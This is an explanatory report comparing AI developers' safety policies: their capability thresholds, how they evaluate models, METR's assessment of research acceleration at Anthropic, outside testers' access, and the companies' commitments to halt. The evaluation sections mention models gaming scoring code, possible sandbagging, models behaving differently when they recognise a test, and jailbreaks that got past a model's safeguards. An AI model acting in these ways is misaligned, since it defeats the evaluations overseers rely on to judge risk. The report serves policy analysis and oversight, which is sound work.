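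Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which a model reaches if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Meta is more concrete about software flaws. Its concern is AI that can find and exploit, at much lower cost, vulnerabilities in popular software that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. Meta also includes large-scale scams, which the other policies mostly leave out. In its scenarios, AI selects and grooms victims, runs tens of thousands of false accounts and launders the proceeds.

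### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is crossed if either of two things happens. The first is that its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. The second is that the overall rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

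Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers train models with three times as much computation, and that their algorithms also become three times as efficient. The gains multiply, so models improve as much as if developers had used nine times the computation with the old algorithms. Anthropic calls this a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two of these years into one:

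- a normal year: 3 × 3 = 9;
- a year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81.

Because the gains compound, an 18-fold gain in a year is only about 1.3 times as fast as a ninefold gain, not twice as fast (log 18 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.32).

By the same figures, the condition is demanding. If AI improves the algorithms but does not speed up the supply of chips, computation still grows threefold. To reach 81, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The pace of algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple for the overall rate to double, and researchers might need to become more than three times as productive for that to happen.

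Anthropic originally described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 reworded this to rule out a reading based on researchers' productivity, which made the threshold harder to reach for most purposes.

In the chip-shortage case that version 3.4 settled, a shortage that halved the pace of progress would cut a year's gain from ninefold to threefold (3 × 3 = 9), and AI tools that doubled the pace would restore it to ninefold. Anthropic compares this gain with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Ninefold a year would only match that rate, so the model would stay below the threshold. The company admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

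The other companies chose different measures, and sometimes very different amounts.

| Company and level | Faster progress | Replacing researchers | Cost condition for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate | All its research scientists and engineers | Within a factor of five of human cost |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent | None |
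| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any team at Google working to improve AI capabilities | Roughly the same as human cost |
| Microsoft, Critical | A major acceleration, together with replacement | The whole process of AI research and development | A fraction of human cost |
| Meta | Substantially faster than historical rates | Tasks typical of a senior research engineer | None |

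If AI progressed two and a half times as fast as before, Anthropic could declare its threshold crossed. Google DeepMind probably would too, though the word "substantially" in its threshold leaves it room to disagree. That speed would be only halfway to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which OpenAI illustrates with a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks instead of about 20. OpenAI and Anthropic use different units, but if the units were the same, five times the normal rate for a year would mean an effective scaleup of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

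The cost conditions can reverse the order of the thresholds. An AI workforce that could do everything Anthropic's researchers do, at three times the cost, would cross Anthropic's threshold. It would probably not reach Google's automation level and would clearly not reach Microsoft's Critical level. OpenAI's definition has no cost condition, so whether the workforce crossed its threshold would depend on whether the agent was superhuman.

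The thresholds also differ in timing. An expected doubling can be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind's acceleration level describes a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so the acceleration has already begun by the time a model meets the definition, but Google DeepMind also sets separate alert thresholds meant to give it warning.

OpenAI has an earlier level for self-improvement, called High, which Anthropic lacks. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI wants major investments in safety and security to be well under way by then. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy had a similar, separate threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. Version 3.4 has only the higher threshold, though Anthropic says it may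 be sensible to add earlier ones.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

Most of these definitions leave someone to decide what "meaningful", "significant" or "substantial" means. A few companies have tried numerical thresholds instead. METR singled out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

xAI's August 2025 framework is the clearest example. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its condition for releasing a model as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when a prompt puts pressure on it to lie. xAI again promised quantitative thresholds in the December 2025 version, which it wrote to comply with Californian law. It has since issued the June 2026 framework, so anyone quoting the MASK figure should attribute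 it to the 2025 text.

Such a rule is easy to check because the benchmark produces a number. If the limit is 50% and a model scores 55%, xAI cannot claim that the model stayed below it. The rule also makes it easy to compare two companies that use the same benchmark in the same way.

But the threshold may use the wrong measure. The LessWrong post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That may be slightly overstated, since a model's readiness to lie is relevant to whether people can control it. Still, a model could score well on short questions about honesty and behave very differently when it has a long task, access to real systems and a reason to evade its monitors. The threshold is also lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

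Magic's policy combines benchmarks with "illustrative" descriptions of dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent. Magic also promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Even a company that favors benchmarks needs to describe the danger first, because otherwise it can't tell whether a benchmark is a good one.

In 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests fixed in advance, explaining that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Microsoft likewise prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is still developing. A description such as "helps a novice create a known threat" will still make sense when today's benchmarks are obsolete.

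A drawback of descriptive thresholds is that the company being judged also interprets them. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Descriptive thresholds may also fit poorly with the EU Code of Practice, which, as METR notes, requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers.

Meta now has the most useful approach, at least for cyberattacks. It starts with simple hacking puzzles in several categories. If the model's chance of solving them within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and need not test further. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it in that setting until it has tested the model on harder, more realistic challenges. These tests may not bring out a model's full abilities, but outsiders can see which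 result leads to which step.

Allowing ten attempts makes the 75% threshold much easier to reach. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, a model needs only about a 13% chance on each one to have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). With a single attempt, it would need a 75% chance on that attempt. A company could therefore weaken a numerical threshold considerably by allowing fewer attempts, without changing the percentage that most people would quote.

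Meta uses a benchmark score to decide when a model needs closer assessment, and descriptions of what the model can do to decide its final rating. To be rated High, a model might have to complete an attack across a realistic corporate network without setting off standard defences, or produce a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. This limits the damage from a poor benchmark, provided that the first test is easy enough for any model that might be dangerous to pass.

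Meta's figures for biological safeguards are less reassuring. Its example of acceptable safeguards uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use, and 40% of the time under typical attempts to get around its safeguards. Meta may raise these levels when the risk is greater, but as written, a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under such attempts and still meet that part of the standard. A descriptive rule requiring "robust" safeguards would sound stricter, but people outside the company could not check whether it was.

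## Comparing how models are evaluated

Two companies could adopt identical thresholds and still classify the same model differently. One might test it just before release, after removing its refusals and spending a week trying to bring out its full capabilities. The other might have run a quick test of the ordinary version months earlier. Most policies give the company considerable freedom over these choices, and a few hardly mention them.

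In December 2025, METR found that seven of the twelve published policies addressed elicitation and nine addressed when or how often to test. Magic and Naver covered timing but not elicitation. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA covered neither. Magic promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models, but did not specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities. xAI listed metrics and procedures it might use, NVIDIA sorted models by capability, intended use and autonomy, and Cohere focused on risks in particular fields.

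If outsiders suspect that one of these five companies tested a model half-heartedly, they have no written commitment to hold it to. METR's count predates xAI's June 2026 framework, so it may be out of date.

### When the tests run

According to METR, policies that set a schedule typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment. A worrying result during training gives the developer time to improve security against theft before the model is finished. Tests after deployment are useful because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

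If developers test models only before release, they may use a model internally for months before testing it. METR argued in a January 2025 post in its *Updates* that a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November, and that staff were already working with its most capable internal model. A rule that applied only at release would not have required Anthropic to test those three models by then.

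How often to test depends on how fast models improve. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a six-month gap between tests, the two rates give very different growth:

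- doubling every 7 months: 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8-fold;
- doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2-fold.

A company that wanted to allow no more than the old 1.8-fold growth between tests would now have to test about every three months.

### How hard the testers try

In one simple elicitation technique, chain-of-thought prompting, testers have the model reason step by step before it answers. In another, best-of-N sampling, they collect several answers and keep the best one. They can also give the model software tools, more time or further training on similar tasks. All of this costs money, but a determined attacker might pay for it too. METR has studied how large a "safety margin" testers should add for improvements that people discover after the test.

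More elicitation doesn't always make an evaluation more accurate. Best-of-N sampling assumes that someone can recognise the best answer. A hacker can, because an exploit either works or fails. A novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which is right, so a best-of-ten score could exaggerate the danger.

Testers must also decide whether to remove the model's misuse filters and trained refusals. If they leave them in place, a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI has tested versions without these protections and concluded that such a version of its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", which implies the same approach.

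Microsoft's wording is less clear. In the version METR excerpted in December 2025, a model counts as low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. Under a literal reading, a very knowledgeable model would qualify if it reliably refused to answer. That standard could be reasonable for a model behind a company's own filters, but not for one whose weights an attacker could download or steal.

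The best practice is surely to test a model both without its safeguards, to see how dangerous it could be, and with them, to see how well they work. Safeguards can fail. In 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

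### From results to a decision

Companies use three main kinds of rule to turn test results into a decision. Under a fixed-score rule, the decision depends on a single number, as with the limit on dishonesty in xAI's August 2025 framework. Under an early-warning rule, the company studies a model more closely if it exceeds a low score on a test that is easy to run. Meta's hacking puzzles work this way, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose. Under an argued-case rule, the company must use all its evidence to make a convincing case that the model is still far from the threshold. Anthropic has moved towards this approach.

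These rules can give three different verdicts on the same results. Suppose a developer has tested a new model's hacking ability and found the following (all the figures are invented):

- On simple puzzles, the model succeeds within ten attempts 82% of the time in its best category.
- It solves 16 of 40 hard challenges, or 40%, with one attempt at each. Its predecessor solved 10% four months earlier.
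- It fails in all five attempts to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network, though it reaches the last stage three times.
- In six of the hard challenges, it writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test.

| Rule | Result that matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score: the threshold is 50% on the hard challenges | 40% | Below the threshold, so the company may release the model |
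| Early-warning score: closer study from 75% on the simple puzzles | 82% | Undecided, so the company holds the release while it studies the model further |
| Argued case: the company must show that the model is far from the threshold | All of the results, including the rapid rise | The case fails, so the company treats the model as over the threshold and strengthens its safeguards |

The fixed-score verdict could easily change because, as with Meta's puzzles, it depends on the number of attempts. With two independent attempts at each hard challenge, the model could score up to 64% (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), and the threshold is 50%.

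A more confident team could also have used the same evidence to argue the opposite, stressing that the model never completed an attack. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a 45% success rate would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). An argued case therefore needs a critical reader, preferably one outside the company.

The early-warning rule seems the best of the three for a company that tests many models, since it reserves the expensive, closer study for models that might need it. But once every new model crosses the warning threshold, the rule no longer distinguishes between them, and the assessment depends entirely on the closer study.

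### Anthropic's move to argued cases

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and repeated every three months. It also called for a buffer, meaning that a test should raise the alarm well before a model became dangerous. The policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls:

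- It had finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which on one reading required an update.
- Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting.
- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. The three days hardly matter, but the missing elicitation is more serious because it makes a model look safer than it is, although Anthropic thought it probably had not underestimated its models by much. The fourth admission is the most revealing because it shows that Anthropic did not really know how much warning its tests would give. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation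 and rough estimates.

Anthropic then extended the cycle to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. That argument has some support, because Anthropic had used the three extra days it took past the earlier deadline to improve its tests. Still, it loosened a rule after breaking it, and models now improve much more in six months than they did in 2024.

The same revision moved Anthropic away from tests fixed in advance, and by early 2026 tests alone could no longer settle one of the main questions, whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February, the company said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a sabotage risk report, which argued that the risk of the model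 undermining the company's work was low. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made risk reports a regular requirement.

METR has critically reviewed several of these arguments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

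### Why measurement is getting harder

Models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure precisely. If a model solves nearly every task in a set, testers cannot tell how far its limit lies beyond the hardest task. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

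Longer tasks are expensive to create because people must first complete them to measure how long they take. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR nevertheless added longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

Other kinds of work have no simple answer to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers train models heavily on work that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics. Automatic marking can be too generous even for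 this work. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests in one popular benchmark.

Performance inside a company can therefore look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, far below 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on such data to argue that time-horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He has a point about the current level of ability, but OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months. Which figures matter more for safety policies depends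 on the danger. Replacing a research team takes judgement on messy problems, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. The higher figures deserve more weight for hacking, where success is easy to check.

A model's behavior during a test can also make its score misleading. In June 2025, METR described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the problem, which made them look more capable than they were. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly, and look less capable than it is. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this review caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that sandbagging was unlikely.

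Models also increasingly recognise tests. METR had already noted this in GPT-5. The November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a larger study, in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 36 capability evaluations and 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

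Models' ability to recognise tests makes alignment evaluations less reliable than it does other evaluations. A model that hacks into a server during a test has that ability whether or not it knows about the test, but a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at other times. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argues that alignment assessments are therefore less reliable than developers' system cards and risk reports suggest. It is also sceptical of tests of whether a model could misbehave undetected, since the model may recognise the test, do badly on purpose, or not have had enough help to show what it can do. According to Redwood, METR broadly shares the companies' view that the assessments are reliable, but with more doubt. Their reliability matters most for policies with a misalignment threshold, because a company might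 take good behaviour in tests as a reason to give a model more access.

### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* covers a company's whole research effort instead of a single model. METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. It worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, records of code output and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

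The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model because it included newer, unreleased models.

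The evidence on what caused the acceleration is weaker. METR was confident that the cause was not simply faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It estimated, very tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the rate of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with people still directing the research.

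Informal staff polls suggested a much bigger effect: employees who used the strongest internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

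METR gave several reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress now look like acceleration. But further automation could soon make progress faster than the estimate implies. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

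The comparison period matters because Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the fastest rate it had previously achieved without much help from AI. If the years METR used were slow, its estimate would overstate how close Anthropic was to the threshold. The confidence interval also includes values above and below two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

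Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

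Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. There are grounds for trusting it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, and Mowshowitz says that METR's team did not expect to find much.

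### What outside testers can see

METR's access to companies has grown quickly. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, for a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

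In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Other outside evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

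Government testers have had a different role. In 2024, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which had different names at the time, jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biological, cyber and software abilities before its release. They found that it completed 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. They also compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, which a company testing only its own products might not do.

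| Outside tester | What it could examine | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot with four companies (early 2026) | The most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning | METR published; it reported no important redactions beyond those the report notes |
| METR, acceleration assessment (August to October 2026) | Anthropic's research data, with some sensitive topics excluded | METR, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
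| METR, staff inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Nearly everything that Anthropic's risk assessors see; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute |
| SecureBio (2026) | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| UK and US government institutes (2024) | A Claude model before release, including its safeguards | The institutes published their results |

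The government institutes could test a model's abilities, but those tests cannot show whether research is accelerating or whether the company is already using an unreleased model internally. METR can investigate both at Anthropic. The American institute had no more power than METR to insist on access, because its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also voluntary.

Other companies may follow Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and both companies have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, as have Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. In the same week that Anthropic announced its terms with METR, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

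## Reading the commitments to halt

If a company finds a dangerous ability in testing before its safeguards are ready, it must decide whether to halt and, if so, whether to halt development or only deployment. Halting development sets it back far more, because rivals keep working, but halting deployment alone doesn't prevent the model from causing harm inside the company.

In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Both totals include Anthropic based on version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced with one that requires delays only if its rivals meet certain conditions. Without Anthropic, the totals are eight for deployment and seven for development.

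Even these totals may be out of date, because Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have issued newer versions than the ones METR counted. xAI's policy may now include a commitment to halt development, since its June 2026 framework follows the EU Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

The counts also group together promises of very different strength. NVIDIA is counted for referring to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and Naver for saying that "in theory" there may be systems it should not deploy. METR doesn't credit Magic with a commitment to halt deployment. But if Magic's tests reveal one of the dangers its policy covers, the company requires safeguards before it makes the model widely available, which is nearly the same commitment.

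### The operative words

The table gives the terms of six companies' commitments to halt. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, it uses the policy versions that METR excerpted in December 2025, so anyone quoting them should give that date and check the current text.

| Company and version | What starts the halt | What stops | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The High level | Deployment | OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk |
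| | The Critical level | "Further development" | OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet its Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A critical capability level, if the risk is not acceptable | Development or deployment | Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable |
| Meta, version 1 (February 2025) | The High level | Release | Safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
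| | The Critical level, if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development | Meta has "identified" adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Any risk that Microsoft "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Development and deployment | "Mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk" |
| Amazon (February 2025) | A critical threshold, if safeguards fall short | Deployment | Amazon has "identified and implemented" further safeguards |
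| xAI (August 2025) | A benchmark score at or over the limit | Deployment | The score falls below the limit |

As the last column shows, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified the safeguards. Read literally, this means the halt would last a month if OpenAI could specify in a month safeguards that would take a year to build. Elsewhere, the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI could not carry on as before, but the company itself judges what is sufficient. OpenAI also leaves open whether "further development" means work on that model alone or on its successors as well.

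Meta's wording has the same weakness, because the company can resume once it has identified adequate safeguards. Unusually, Meta can also end a halt by revising the framework that imposed it. When a model appears to reach the Critical level, Meta pauses to investigate whether any other barrier would still prevent a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This is sensible up to a point, since an attacker with perfect instructions may still lack the materials.

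Amazon's policy has the best condition for ending a halt, because the company must first put the new safeguards in place, but it makes no commitment about development. Microsoft's policy has the broadest trigger, because the company commits to halting both development and deployment if it identifies any risk under its framework that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

Google DeepMind's policy contains no plain promise to halt. It lists circumstances in which the company would consider the risk acceptable for "further development or deployment", but introduces them with "for example", so a model that met none of them could still pass on other grounds. The company is firmer about release, which requires internal approval of a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable). Large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research requires the same approval.

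xAI's halt is the easiest to check. Besides the limit on dishonesty, xAI set a limit of "less than 1 out of 20" on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On a set of 200 questions, nine answers would pass and ten would fail. But xAI could end this halt by training the model to refuse more often, even if the underlying knowledge remained and a clever prompt could still extract it.

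Each company declares its own halt. At OpenAI the chief executive decides, and at Google DeepMind an "appropriate governance function" does. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon name no decision-maker and write only "we". None of these clauses lets an outsider start a halt or requires an outsider's consent to end one. For example, before OpenAI restarted a large training run in August 2026, it set the new safety requirements itself and judged that it had met them.

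In August 2026, OpenAI also described a monitoring procedure that can halt activity because of what a model does, rather than what it could do. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed a similar default for whole training runs. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, allows training to continue unless a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice, so for now the proposal is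 a statement of intent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have the strictest halt of any major developer. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safety procedures fell behind its models, and version 2.0, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not yet provide. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's name for a set of stronger defences against misuse and theft. The steps were:

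1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, if these gave the same level of assurance.
2. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from users and substitute a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. Meanwhile, it would not train any model of equal or greater ability. If a model in training caught up, Anthropic would pause until it had implemented the security standard and established that it was sufficient.

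No measure in the table above is as drastic as deleting the weights. The pause also covered every comparable model, and Anthropic could not end it with a plan alone.

The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, traces the change. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 until the promise ended 16 months later, Anthropic could lower its requirements if even one other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or would imminently do so, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic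 also had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise to halt. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

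Some unilateral commitments remain. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do. But its policy no longer specifies what the company must stop doing if those protections fail.

### When Anthropic must now delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces the old pause with commitments for three scenarios. Two of these commitments can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold could not trigger either commitment.

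The first scenario, "Anthropic in the lead", applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the obligation lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if it had a six-month lead and a year of safety work to do, it might stop for six months and then resume with half the work undone.

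The opposite case, "Competitors have strong safety measures", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of them cannot, the commitment does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay until it can.

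The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", applies to individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay anything in the meantime.

None of these commitments requires a delay when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the omission is clearly deliberate. In such a case, Anthropic would rely on its risk reports. If it concluded that the industry was creating high risk, and partly justified going ahead by its own small share of that risk, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors, how this affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it had done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It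 must also acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic might pause even where Appendix A does not require it, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so. A board member could reasonably quote that sentence to argue for a pause, but nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Whether the change was justified

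Anthropic has a reasonable case for withdrawing its promise to pause. The public cares about the total risk from AI, and one company's pause might not reduce it. A company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure is also more honest if it withdraws the promise beforehand. And a rule that forces a company to stop when a model crosses a threshold gives it a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Removing that rule could make Anthropic's risk assessments more candid, especially now that it has to state the absolute risk.

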